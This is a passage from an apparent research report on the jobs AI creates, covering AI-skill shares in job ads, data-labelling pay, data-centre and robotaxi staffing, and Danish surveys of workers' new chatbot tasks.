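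Keypunching, the closest earlier equivalent to prompting, lasted for decades as a job because it needed trained typists. Prompting at its simplest requires little more than ordinary language, so employers could leave it to their existing staff. AI became easy to use so quickly that operating it never became a separate job open to ordinary workers.

### How many employers ask for AI skills

Published figures for the share of American job ads that involve AI vary by a factor of more than three, partly because the share is rising quickly and partly because the counting rules differ. Many of the figures come from Lightcast's job-ad data. According to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly report on the state of AI, counts an ad as an AI job if it lists at least one AI skill, which can be in AI ethics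 and governance as well as technical work. Lightcast updates the list of skills every year and added 24 for the 2026 report, so part of the measured growth may come from the additions.

Interview Query's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index* (2026) reported that employers asked for AI skills in 2.5% of Lightcast's American job ads in 2025, up 55% in a year. The *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, also uses Lightcast's ads but gives 2.8%, or more than a million ads, up 66%. Galeano and colleagues, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, counted 1.7% in 2024. They identified these ads using 349 skills and chose 55 of the skills by hand, including Apache Spark, a program for processing large amounts of data.

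The job site Indeed counts an ad as related to AI if it contains a word or phrase such as "machine learning", "data science" or "ChatGPT", even if the employer isn't asking for a skill. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that 5.9% of American ads met this looser definition in June 2026, compared with a previous peak of 3.3% in 2022.

| Who counted | Period | What counts | Share of American ads |
|---|---|---|---|
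| Galeano and colleagues | 2024 | At least one of 349 AI skills | 1.7% |
| Stanford's AI Index | 2025 | At least one of about 300 AI skills | 2.5% |
| PwC | 2025 | AI skills | 2.8% |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | December 2025 | Any AI-related keyword | 4.2% |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | June 2026 | Any AI-related keyword | 5.9% |

Many of the ads in Indeed's count have little to do with building or using AI. Indeed Hiring Lab examined the words around each mention of AI in several hundred thousand ads from July 2024 to June 2025. About 52% concerned building AI or using it directly. Roughly 25% did not make clear what AI had to do with the job, as when a company called itself "AI-first", and 13.6% concerned software that the employer used to recruit people. If the same proportions held in June 2026, about 3.1% of all ads were for jobs that involve building or using AI, much closer to the figures based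 on skills.

Mentions of AI in job ads are least reliable as a sign of AI work in the jobs most open to ordinary workers. In food preparation and service, 95% of the ads that mentioned AI did so because the employer used it in hiring. A restaurant might, for example, tell applicants to expect text messages from an automated system. In nursing and medical-technician jobs, the figure was around 70%. Among drivers' ads that mentioned AI, 47% referred to software that matches trucks with loads, which does affect the work. Counting every ad that mentions AI would therefore suggest that AI jobs were opening to waiters, when nearly all of those ads mentioned it only because of the hiring process.

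According to Indeed Hiring Lab, there were 134% more job ads mentioning AI at the end of 2025 than in February 2020, but only 6% more ads of all kinds. In technology occupations, ads mentioning AI rose by about 45% while total ads fell by 34%. The rising share of ads that mention AI doesn't mean that AI is creating jobs at the same rate, because some of these ads are for new posts and others are for posts that employers would have advertised anyway, with a line about AI added.

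### Building AI or using it

Neither count separates the people who build AI from those who use it. Indeed's 52% includes both, and an employer can ask for the same skill from either. The occupations give some indication of the split. In December 2025, 45% of ads for data and analytics jobs mentioned AI, as did at least 20% of those in software development, IT systems and scientific research. Many of these are servicing jobs. During 2025, the share of ads mentioning AI rose from 8.4% to 14.9% in marketing and from 4.4% to 8.8% in human resources, where most people would be using AI tools.

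User jobs therefore seem to be growing quickly from a low base, but jobs building AI systems are growing too. Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) reports that ads asking for skills with AI agents rose by more than 280% in 2025, to nearly 90,000 in the United States. Lightcast interprets this as a move from talking to AI systems towards building systems that can act inside a business. Employers mostly seem to want software developers to set these systems up.

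Both counts leave out servicing jobs that require no knowledge of AI. In its June 2026 review, Indeed Hiring Lab reported a surge in ads for work on new data centres, including ads for installation and maintenance workers with electrical knowledge. Such ads need not mention AI. The Australian job site SEEK tracks data-centre ads separately from ads mentioning AI skills. In the year to October 2026, data-centre ads rose by 78.7% and ads mentioning AI skills by 72.6%, while ads of all kinds fell by 6.4%, according to Dynamic Business' *What SEEK’s new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking*.

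### Schooling in AI ads

AI skills are still mainly something employers ask of graduates. Galeano and colleagues grouped ads from 2024 by the minimum schooling that employers stated.

| Minimum schooling in the ad | Share asking for an AI skill, 2024 |
|---|---|
| High school diploma or equivalent | 0.5% |
| Associate degree | 1.4% |
| Bachelor's degree | 4.7% |
| Master's degree | 5.0% |
| Doctorate or professional degree | 5.3% |

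Employers who wanted a bachelor's degree were about nine times as likely to ask for an AI skill as those who wanted a high school diploma. Only 9% of private-sector AI ads and nearly 19% of public-sector ones were at high school or associate-degree level. If about a tenth of the 628,000 AI ads were at these levels, that would be some 60,000 of the roughly 37 million ads that year. Even this overstates the number open to ordinary workers, because some of these ads ask for an associate degree, which usually takes two years.

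The AI ads below bachelor's level are also concentrated in a few occupations. Employers asked for AI skills in 6.2% of ads for computer and mathematical jobs at this level, but in 0.7% of those for management jobs. Six of the ten skills they requested most often were the same as for graduates. These look like technical jobs that a person with a two-year degree might get, and there is little sign of a separate class of simpler AI work. Ads for data labelling might be an exception, but these counts don't identify them.

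Lightcast's *Degree Requirements are Dropping* finds that employers have been asking for degrees less often overall, but are more likely to ask for one when a job involves AI skills. Lightcast therefore rejects the idea that the spread of AI explains the general fall in degree requirements.

### Whether AI is opening to ordinary workers faster

People have taken up generative AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet. Close to 53% of the population was using it within three years of its mass-market launch, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A tool that half the population can use is already simple enough for standardization. But using a chatbot at home is different from getting a job because of it, and job advertisements are better evidence of the latter.

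Galeano and colleagues give the share, for several different years, of jobs requiring an associate degree that ask for AI skills, so the share can be compared over time.

| | 2010 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads requiring an associate degree | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| All ads | 0.5% | 1.3% | 1.7% |

Between 2010 and 2023, the share of job advertisements involving AI doubled for associate-degree jobs and grew about 2.6 times for all jobs, so AI work was becoming more concentrated among graduates. In 2024 the share rose by about three-quarters for associate-degree jobs and by about a third overall, which brought growth over the whole period to about three and a half times for both. The 2024 rise could be AI work beginning to spread quickly to more kinds of jobs after ChatGPT arrived, or it could be a good year for a small number of technical jobs. The second explanation is at least as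 likely, because most of the growth was in computer occupations.

Machine learning jobs have not opened unusually quickly to workers without bachelor's degrees. In 2024, machine learning was 32 years past its emergence year. At that age, about half of the average technology's jobs are college-level on Kalyani and colleagues' measure, but only 9% of private-sector AI ads in 2024 were below bachelor's level. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is based on the schooling of people in the occupation and the second on the employer's stated minimum, which some ads omit. Still, the 9% figure is hard to reconcile with AI jobs opening faster than those in other technologies before 2024.

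It is too early to tell from job ads whether generative AI jobs are opening up to workers without a college education. Kalyani and colleagues' ads end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. At the rates they measured, the college share of a technology's jobs would fall by 1 to 2 percentage points in ChatGPT's first four years, too little to notice among the yearly changes in who advertises online. Even at five times the slower of those rates, the share would fall by less than 5 points.

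The growth in marketing and human resources shows that AI is spreading across occupations, but mostly to ones that graduates already hold. Job ads may be a poor guide to whether it is also spreading to call centres, shops and warehouses. An employer who gives call-centre staff a tool that suggests replies has no reason to ask applicants for AI skills if anyone can learn to use it in an afternoon.

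## Reports from today's AI jobs: data labelling, data centres and robotaxis

Job advertisements show whom an employer hopes to hire, while workers' accounts and studies of particular sites show what the work involves, how people got the job, what it pays and how long it lasts. These accounts and studies are weak evidence of how many jobs there are. Reporters can interview only workers who are willing to talk, and companies choose which staff numbers to publish. Some workers may also be counted more than once, because one person may work for two labelling firms in the same month and one crew of electricians may be counted at three data centres.

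### General data labelling

Most labellers who work on chatbots judge answers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI companies build values into their models, quotes Anthropic's description of the tasks. Labellers choose the answer they prefer, score answers against a list of criteria, and try to provoke the model into unsafe behaviour so that its developers can fix the weakness. Outside platforms hire and manage these workers for Anthropic. Other AI companies use similar chains of contractors, so labellers often don't know whose model they are working on.

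In the United States this work is easy to enter and badly paid. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 American data workers and interviews with 15. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

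The hourly rate overstates what many of them earn for their time. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, a quarter spent more than eight, and only 30% were paid for waiting. Someone on the median pay and hours who also waits three unpaid hours a week makes about $13.60 for each hour at the desk, or about $11.80 with eight hours of waiting. The percentages may not hold for all American labellers, because the union wants to organise these workers and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Labellers elsewhere describe a similar pattern of short paid weeks and unpaid waiting.

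Pay is far lower in poorer countries. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya who read and labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Their employer, the outsourcing firm Sama, had ended its contract with OpenAI eight months early.

Choosing the better of two chatbot answers doesn't require a degree, but most of the people hired to do it can still be graduates. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described an early group of labellers whom they had found on two online job platforms and chosen mainly for how much work they did. More than 70% of the group had an undergraduate or master's degree, according to *Decoding Alignment*.

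One academic project shows how employers set pay by expertise. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of how safely AI systems tutor students, the researchers hired three groups of labellers:

| Labellers | Requirement | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, checking that examples suit the subject | Not stated with the pay | $5 |
| 24 online workers | Degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and fluent English | $10 |
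| 3 doctoral students | At least two years of teaching or tutoring | $15 |

The researchers say $5 was above the local minimum wage wherever they recruited for the first stage. It is below the American federal minimum of $7.25, so those labellers almost certainly lived in poorer countries. The doctoral students earned the same as the median worker in the American survey, which suggests a labeller's location can affect pay as much as training does.

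### Expert labelling

凤凰网's 2026 report *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") describes a writer who lost her content marketing work when companies began using ChatGPT for it. The report calls her Katya, a pseudonym, because she feared retaliation. A LinkedIn advertisement offering copywriting at $45 an hour or more led her to Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers.

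An AI interviewer questioned her by video about her résumé. Weeks later she received an offer by email and had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Mercor then added her to a chat channel where several hundred people were already working. Each wrote a question that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer, and a detailed list of the criteria that made the answer ideal. A single task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Managers referred to the AI developer only as "the client".

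Katya liked the work and said it felt like a real job. Two days after she started, the project stopped without warning, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. She had been saving for a deposit on a flat. Mercor next offered her work at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with a briefing 45 minutes later, and she accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

In practice, jobs like Katya's are closed to ordinary workers. She had a degree, postgraduate study and years of professional writing experience. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the workforce as laid-off corporate professionals, underemployed writers, people adding a side job to full-time work, and new holders of advanced degrees who cannot find anything better. Few chose labelling as a career, and for many it is a stopgap after losing another job, sometimes because of AI. The Star's *The work of helping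 AI destroy work* (2026) reports on start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach AI models their own jobs. In the American survey, 52% of workers believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own.

### The move from general to expert labellers

AI developers had a technical reason to want different labellers. Models that learned mainly from people's ratings became good at sounding clever but remained unreliable, as 凤凰网 explains. Software was the exception, because a computer can check whether a program runs, so a model can try thousands of times and learn from each failure. Financial analyses and advertisements have no such test, so developers began paying professionals to write strict criteria for good work in their fields, and have spent billions of dollars on this.

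Some companies' decisions fit this account. Mercor began as a recruitment agency that matched foreign engineers with technology firms, but changed its business because so many AI developers wanted professionals who could write training data. Investors valued it at $10 billion in 2025, and it says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. In September 2025 Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's xAI had laid off at least 500 of its roughly 1,500 labellers. The company told staff that it would scale back its "general AI tutors" and increase the number of specialists tenfold.

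But on her second project, Katya scored a chatbot's conversations on whether it followed instructions and used the right tone. Many of the users seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. A company known for its experts was still buying this kind of general labelling in bulk, though different people were now doing it. If graduates without other work are available on short notice, a labelling firm has little reason to look further, and a task that an ordinary worker could do goes to someone with a master's degree.

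The 30,000 a week is also a count of people, not full-time jobs. Some may have worked for two days, as Katya did on her first project, and others for 50 hours.

Like data labellers, keypunch operators supplied input that computers could not yet get without people, but their job lasted for decades and their typing was useful in any office. A labeller's job can end from one week to the next, and there is little sign that it leads to other work, although expert labellers still have their own profession if it survives.

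### One data centre in numbers

Building a data centre takes a large crew for a short time, and running it takes a small staff. *Data Centers* (2026), a study of computing infrastructure in Brazil and elsewhere, lists the work needed to design and build one: civil engineering, architecture, electrical installation, telecommunications, automation, refrigeration and security. Once running, a data centre needs people to operate, maintain and guard it and to look after its specialised equipment.

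According to the corporate-location magazine Site Selection, more than 1,300 people worked on the construction of Meta's data centre in Sarpy County, Nebraska, at the peak, and more than 300 work there now. The construction jobs were temporary, so the operating jobs could well add up to more work over the life of the building. If the average crew was half the size of the peak and construction took four years, it provided 1,300 × 0.5 × 4 = 2,600 person-years of work. The permanent staff would match that in just under nine years.

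Most of the crew would have been qualified tradespeople, so the openings for beginners were for apprentices, helpers and labourers. If one worker in five at Sarpy's peak had been an apprentice, there would have been 260 apprentices. But an American electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, and a data centre of ordinary size takes about 18 to 24 months to build, so one such project is too short to train an electrician from start to finish. An apprentice has to follow the contractor to the next project, which may be a data centre in another state or a nearby hospital.

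The same is true of qualified workers, and many of them travel. The economist Michael Hicks told The Verge Today that anyone driving past a data centre sees construction workers, and that the local hotels are packed. Workers staying in those hotels don't add to the number of county residents with jobs. The country may not have gained a job either, if an electrician on the site would otherwise have been wiring a factory. At a discussion held by the think tank Brookings on data centres in rural communities, participants found it hard to separate new jobs from the movement of building workers between projects.

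### Why the published figures differ

Two estimates of the jobs created by a 100-megawatt data centre differ sevenfold for construction and nearly twelvefold for permanent jobs.

| Source | What the figure covers | Building jobs | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) | Local jobs at a model American site | 1,700 | 160 |
| FGV Projetos, in *Data Centers* | Direct and indirect jobs from a model Brazilian site for AI | 12,560 | 1,860 |
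| AGC, an American builders' trade group | One modelled mid-sized site in Ohio | 9,700 | not given |
| Site Selection | Meta's site in Sarpy County | 1,300 at peak | 300 |

The three modelled rows come from input–output models. The analyst starts with a company's planned spending and uses tables of what each industry buys from the others to trace the money to suppliers, to their suppliers, and often to the shops where workers spend their wages. The analyst then converts the spending into a number of jobs. A study that stops at the county line finds far fewer jobs than one that traces the money across the country. The models also assume that everyone hired would otherwise have been idle, so they give gross figures. Scala Data Centers and Norgás, which both have an interest in the result, paid for the Brazilian estimate.

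*Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026), a review of the American evidence, notes that estimates of net effects are typically smaller when the method accounts for displaced jobs. It describes long-run job creation as modest relative to the investment, with fewer permanent jobs than construction jobs, though the permanent ones usually pay better. Permanent jobs in the American model site pay about $50,000 a year on average, a decent but not high wage. Some, such as security guard, are open to ordinary workers.

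### What counties gained

Researchers have also used official employment records to compare counties that got data centres with counties that did not. The counties that got them were already growing faster, so a study described in Site Selection compared each one with a weighted mix of other counties whose employment had followed the same path before the data centre arrived. Over five to six years, private employment rose 4 to 5% above the level in the comparison mix, and construction employment rose 11% above it. According to Site Selection, some industry-sponsored reports did not account for the faster earlier growth and overstated the effect on jobs threefold.

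Other studies find smaller gains. Georgia Tech reports that two of its researchers, Yue and Zeng, estimate that data centres raise county employment by about 3.5%, with most of the benefit going to metropolitan areas. A study published by Brookings found a gain of roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county and no change in wages. In *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, Hicks used the dates of companies' applications for Texas tax incentives to estimate when each centre was built. Hicks found that the net effect on long-term employment in Texas counties was about zero, because losses elsewhere in the same sector cancelled the gains.

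These results differ more than they appear to. In a county with 50,000 private-sector jobs, a rise of 4 to 5% would be 2,000 to 2,500 jobs, at least ten times the Brookings figure. A single site with 300 staff can't explain a rise that large. A county that gets one large data centre often gets several more, and some of the extra growth may come from whatever attracted the companies. The smaller estimates fit the staffing of actual data centres better, so they are probably closer to the effect of a single one.

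The studies agree more on timing. In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) find that employment gains last and that the effect on construction is strongest in the early years. They also find that house prices rise, followed later by electricity prices. Ordinary workers pay these higher prices whether or not they get one of the jobs.

Some of the lasting jobs are outside the data centre. Bahar and Wright (2026), in *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?*, studied sites that large cloud and AI companies run for themselves. Employment in the information sector rose by 22% in the host counties. Most of the gain was in a catch-all category called other information services, and a smaller part was in telecommunications. The operators' own staff are counted separately, under data processing and hosting. These information services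 and telecommunications jobs tend to need more schooling than concrete work. Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026), in *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity*, conclude that the usual deal between a company and a county brings short-term building work and tax revenue but little durable benefit. They think companies now compete so hard for land and electricity that counties can bargain for more.

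### Robotaxis: what became of the driver's tasks

A taxi driver does much more than drive. For *Shifting, Not Shrinking?*, Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2023) rode in robotaxis, interviewed 13 experts and used two earlier studies of taxi and Uber drivers to list the tasks and find out who does each one now.

| Task | Taxi or ride-hailing service | Robotaxi service |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Driver | The car |
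| Cleaning, refuelling or charging, starting up | Driver | Service technician |
| Dealing with a crash or the police | Driver | Field support agent |
| Answering passengers' questions | Driver, sometimes with an app | Remote assistant and app |
| Watching the car from a distance | Nobody | Remote assistant |
| Repairs | Mechanic | Mechanic, with extra work on sensors |

In *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions* (2026), Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston describe three ways this happens. Companies split the tasks of one role among several, combine tasks into a new or larger role, and add "scaffolding", roles that support the automated system. Some of these supporting roles are temporary. In 2022 several companies still employed people to spread robotaxis evenly around a city, and Kaplan and colleagues expected that role to shrink as the software improved.

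### Depot workers

Cleaning and charging robotaxis are among the most accessible servicing jobs that AI has created. *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026) interviews a handler who worked at Waymo's San Francisco depots, and Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* (2026) summarises the interview. The handler made sure that each car was in the right parking space, charged it, collected its data and dealt with technical faults. Dirty cars, including one in which a passenger had left two pigs' heads on the back seat, went to a separate cleaner. Many cars needed cleaning on weekend nights, because there was no driver to discourage passengers from being sick.

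The handler worked for a contractor, Transdev, rather than for Waymo, and earned $29 an hour. Training was orientation sessions with three companies, then a week on the job. Handlers moved between depots and found out where they would work only two hours before a shift. Other employers offer similar terms. Ami Arroyo's *Autonomous Vehicle Base Operations Associate* (2026) is a contract job in San Francisco, also at $29 an hour, that involves fuelling and cleaning vehicles and launching software. Hertz's *Autonomous Vehicle Depot Operator* is a full-time job in Mountain View, at $25 an hour or more, preparing cars for Uber's robotaxi service.

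The depot job pays nearly twice what the median American data labeller earns and requires no degree, though San Francisco is an expensive city. Depot workers have to be there in person at night, so the employer can't send the work to Kenya or the Philippines, which may be why the job looks like an exception to the rule that accessible jobs pay little.

### Remote assistants

Remote assistance for robotaxis can be done from abroad. When a Waymo car meets something it cannot interpret, it sends a question to an assistant, who looks at the camera views and answers. The car keeps control and may reject the advice. Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Half are in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers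 for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Applicants need a driving licence and a clean record, and must pass drug tests and checks of their colour vision and spatial sense. Waymo lists no degree requirement, so the job is probably open to ordinary workers. The company hasn't published the pay.

The figure of 70 is the number of Waymo assistants on duty, though Jalopnik took it as the total employed. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Seventy posts therefore need about 290 people, or one for every ten cars, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

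Nobody outside the industry knows how much help robotaxis need. Senator Edward J. Markey's staff questioned seven companies for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), and all refused to say how often their remote assistants intervene. Waymo was the only one with assistants overseas, and it requires them to hold a local driving licence rather than an American one. Tesla's assistants can take over and drive the car at up to 10 miles an hour. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information. If regulators required an American licence, the overseas half of Waymo's assistant jobs, about 150, would probably move to the United States.

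### Workers per car

No robotaxi company publishes its total staffing, but the reports allow a rough estimate for Waymo. Jalopnik reports about 70 workers per Waymo depot. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026*, counted about 200 cars at one depot on an October afternoon. At that ratio of one depot worker for every 2.9 cars, the February fleet of 3,000 would have about 1,050 depot workers. Adding the 290 remote assistants brings the total to around 1,340 people, or 0.45 per car.

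In the same month, those cars provided about 400,000 rides a week. A driver completing two rides an hour would provide 80 in a 40-hour week, so the same rides would have taken 5,000 full-time drivers. On these assumptions, the robotaxi service uses 73% fewer people, or 80% fewer if the depot also looked after 100 cars that were out on the road when Herger counted. Including mechanics and roadside helpers would lower these percentages.

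*Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024) reached a similar result with a much more careful model, based on 27 interviews, company documents and the researchers' own observations. It estimates that moving from taxis to robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57 to 76%, while the remaining jobs would pay better on average.

The robotaxi industry is still too small for its job losses or new jobs to show in national figures. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, cites an International Energy Agency count of about 8,000 robotaxis worldwide at the end of 2025. At 0.45 workers per vehicle, that fleet would employ 3,600 people, whereas Kaplan and colleagues put American taxi and ride-hailing jobs at more than 830,000. Salvador adds that the new jobs may not be where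 displaced drivers live. For example, a driver in a small town can't easily take a night shift at a depot in San Francisco.

Roadside work for robotaxis mostly goes to people who already do other work. In Los Angeles, Waymo has used an app called Honk to get tow-truck drivers to shut car doors and move stranded cars. Fortune reports that a tow can pay up to $80, but finding the car can take up to an hour. A driver who spends an hour finding a car and earns $24 for closing its door makes less than a depot worker, even before paying for fuel.

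Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, emphasises the skilled jobs instead. Fortune (2026) quotes Mawakana as saying that people still rotate the tyres and work on the vehicles, and that the company funds scholarships for technicians and has helped Bronx Community College set up an automotive technology programme. These are good routes into a trade, but a college programme usually takes more than a year, so the jobs it leads to count as closed under the one-year rule.

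### Other robots, and people who train them

Robots outside the taxi business often add work to existing jobs. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) describes fieldwork on delivery robots that companies present as autonomous. Field operators, whose servicing jobs were new, set the robots up each morning, drove them by hand to their waiting positions, and hid in nearby buildings, coming out only if a customer struggled to collect an order. Shop staff also had more to do in their existing jobs. A human rider could wait or help, but the delivery platform sent the shop repeated alerts and automated calls if an order was late.

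*Walking with Robots* (2026) describes an airport where two cleaners looked after the floor-cleaning robots. They rode the machines to the right hall, took them up in the lift, and called the manufacturer when one malfunctioned. In Chennai, the robot Bandicoot goes into sewers in place of people. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) gives robot operator, a job taken by retrained sanitation workers, as an example of a new role. The case is striking because the workers had little schooling and their old job was deadly. But Ravindran and colleagues say their examples are illustrations, not a representative sample, and they don't give the number of operators or say what happened to the sanitation workers who did not retrain.

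Other people are paid to record their movements so that robots can be trained on them. The Los Angeles Times reported in November 2025 on workers in southern India who folded towels hundreds of times with cameras strapped to their foreheads, so that an American client could train robots to do it. Almost anyone can learn this physical form of data labelling in a day, but demand for it will last only as long as training robots requires more examples.

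### Automating the servicing jobs

Chopra suspected in 2017 that software would take over the human roles in running AI. In the most skilled roles, much of this has happened. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Programming was among the first skilled work to shift to AI because, as with labelling, a computer can check the output, in this case whether the code runs.

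The laboratories will not necessarily need fewer engineers. If AI makes each experiment cheaper, a laboratory may run many more of them, and someone has to choose the experiments and judge the results. *Careers at Waymo*, a page run by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), still listed 361 jobs, including machine-learning research internships for doctoral students at $85 an hour. But AI first took over the routine coding that beginners used to learn on. Ravindran and colleagues report that India's largest IT companies, which hire many new graduates, added a net 17 employees in the first nine months of the 2026 financial year. They take this as a sign that demand for beginners is falling sharply, although weak demand from foreign clients could have had the same effect. They also describe a new role, the forward deployed engineer, who works at a customer's site to get AI systems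 running, but such jobs suit experienced people.

Cleaning a car is harder to automate than writing code, because cars get dirty in so many ways and a robot that fails may damage the seats. In 2022 an expert whom Kaplan and colleagues interviewed imagined cars that drove themselves to the charger and through the car wash. Waymo has since advertised for a machine-learning engineer to automate charging, interior cleaning and vehicle inspection at its depots with robots. It is also seeking an undergraduate summer intern for depot automation at $60 an hour, about twice the wage of the workers whose tasks the intern would help to automate.

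## Surveys of workers and firms using AI

Job titles and advertisements rarely show the tasks that AI adds to existing jobs, such as correcting a chatbot's answers. To count such tasks, researchers have to ask workers or their employers.

### New tasks in 11 Danish occupations

The most detailed count comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in late 2023 and late 2024 with the national statistics office, which can send a survey to every Dane's digital mailbox. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time: accountants, customer support specialists, financial advisers, human resources staff, IT support specialists, journalists, legal professionals, marketing professionals, office clerks, software developers and teachers. They invited 115,000 people each time, and about 25,000 completed each survey. Most of the results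 come from the 2024 answers, which covered 7,000 workplaces. Official registers supplied each person's monthly earnings, hours and occupation from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 until December 2024.

Only about one in five people answered the survey, and keen chatbot users might have been more likely to respond. To check, Humlum and Vestergaard randomly varied the size of the prize they offered for taking part. People offered bigger prizes were more likely to respond, but those who did had used chatbots about as much as other respondents.

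When employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 8% of the people who used them at work had entirely new tasks as a result, and 5% had more of their existing tasks. When employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them or trained staff to use them, about 17% of users had new tasks.

Among workers who had never used a chatbot at work, 4% reported more work because of chatbots, as did 10% of the teachers in this group. Most of the teachers who reported more work were monitoring and responding to their pupils' use of AI. Among all workers, including chatbot users, 8.4% had new tasks, according to an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025).

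A new task takes up much less time than a new job. The same version reports that users spent 2.2% of their working hours on chatbots. If the new tasks took about that long, they would fill 0.18% of all working time in these occupations (0.084 × 0.022), equivalent to 18 full-time jobs for every 10,000 workers. Users also said that chatbots saved them 2.8% of their hours. Since about six in ten respondents were users, the time saved is equivalent to roughly 170 full-time jobs per 10,000 workers. The new tasks may well take longer than assumed here, but they would have to take about nine times as long to absorb the time saved. Most users (85%) spent at least some of the saved time on other parts of their existing job.

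### What the new tasks are

Respondents described their new tasks in their own words, and two people sorted the answers. Depending on the occupation, between 53% and 91% of the new tasks directly involved AI. The others included meeting more customers in the time chatbots had freed. The table covers only tasks that involved AI.

| Kind of new task | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Producing content with AI | 42% | A marketer prompts a chatbot for product descriptions; a clerk has it draft routine letters |
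| Checking and policing AI | 35% | A journalist fact-checks AI text; a teacher looks for AI-written homework |
| Fitting AI into the workplace | 26% | A developer tunes a coding assistant; a teacher redesigns exams |

The shares add up to 103%, perhaps because some tasks, such as writing a law firm's AI policy, fit two categories.

Nearly all these people hold user jobs, but a few of their tasks are servicing work. Some customer support specialists now feed the questions they have resolved into the company's chatbot so that it can answer them next time. This is a form of data labelling, but no count of data labellers includes these specialists, whose jobs are fairly easy to enter. The work may also leave them with fewer questions to answer.

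The survey provides little evidence about most ordinary workers, because Humlum and Vestergaard chose 11 occupations in which chatbots were likely to matter most. Several of these usually require a degree. Office clerks and customer support specialists are the closest to accessible jobs, and the survey leaves out cleaners, drivers, care workers and shop assistants.

### Pay, hours and changes of occupation

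People who used chatbots at work earned more than similar colleagues who did not, by about 9% if their employer encouraged chatbot use and 4% if not, but these gaps were just as large before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how the two groups' earnings changed after November 2022, and found no difference. Their estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction on earnings or recorded hours.

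Chatbots also brought no gain in pay for people who used them every day, people who said they saved more than an hour a day, or people with new AI tasks. Teachers' pay in Denmark is mostly set in central agreements, which might explain why extra tasks did not raise it, but software developers and marketing staff negotiate their own pay and saw no gain either. When asked directly, 97.7% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

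These comparisons would miss an effect that was the same for users and non-users. Humlum and Vestergaard think any such effect is small, partly because 99.5% of non-users also reported no change in earnings. Recorded hours measure workload less well than earnings measure pay, since a teacher who examines suspicious essays at home may not record the time.

Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation. Between November 2022 and December 2024, the time they worked in their latest occupation rose by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users. The link was strongest for IT support and, to some extent, office work, which don't require formal qualifications. There was no link for teachers and accountants, who need years of study. Perhaps chatbots help people into jobs they couldn't previously have done, which would make some existing jobs more accessible without creating any.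 Or perhaps people use chatbots more after changing jobs because they have more to ask.

Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for chatbot users who changed occupation than for other employed Danes. Most of the other Danes had presumably stayed in the same occupation, and people often change occupation for better pay, so chatbots probably account for only part of the gap.

Workplaces that encouraged chatbots neither grew nor shrank relative to others. The number of jobs for people aged 22 to 25 fell in several of the occupations, but no faster at these workplaces than at others. These Danish results describe the end of 2024, before AI agents were in everyday use. In the United States, the share of workers using generative AI at work has risen from 33% to 45%, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, so the Danish results may already understate both the new tasks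 and their effects.

### Whether firms cut, hired or retrained

Surveys of employers are more recent. Every August since 2024, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has asked firms in New York and northern New Jersey whether they use AI and how it has affected their staffing decisions. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), a post on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that 61% of service firms and 51% of manufacturers now use it. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks similar questions in Britain, and The Next Web (2026) and UKTN's *UK businesses use AI to support staff, not replace them* (2026) report the results for June 2026.

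| Firms using AI | Cut staff because of AI | Hired fewer than they would have | Added staff because of AI | Retrained staff |
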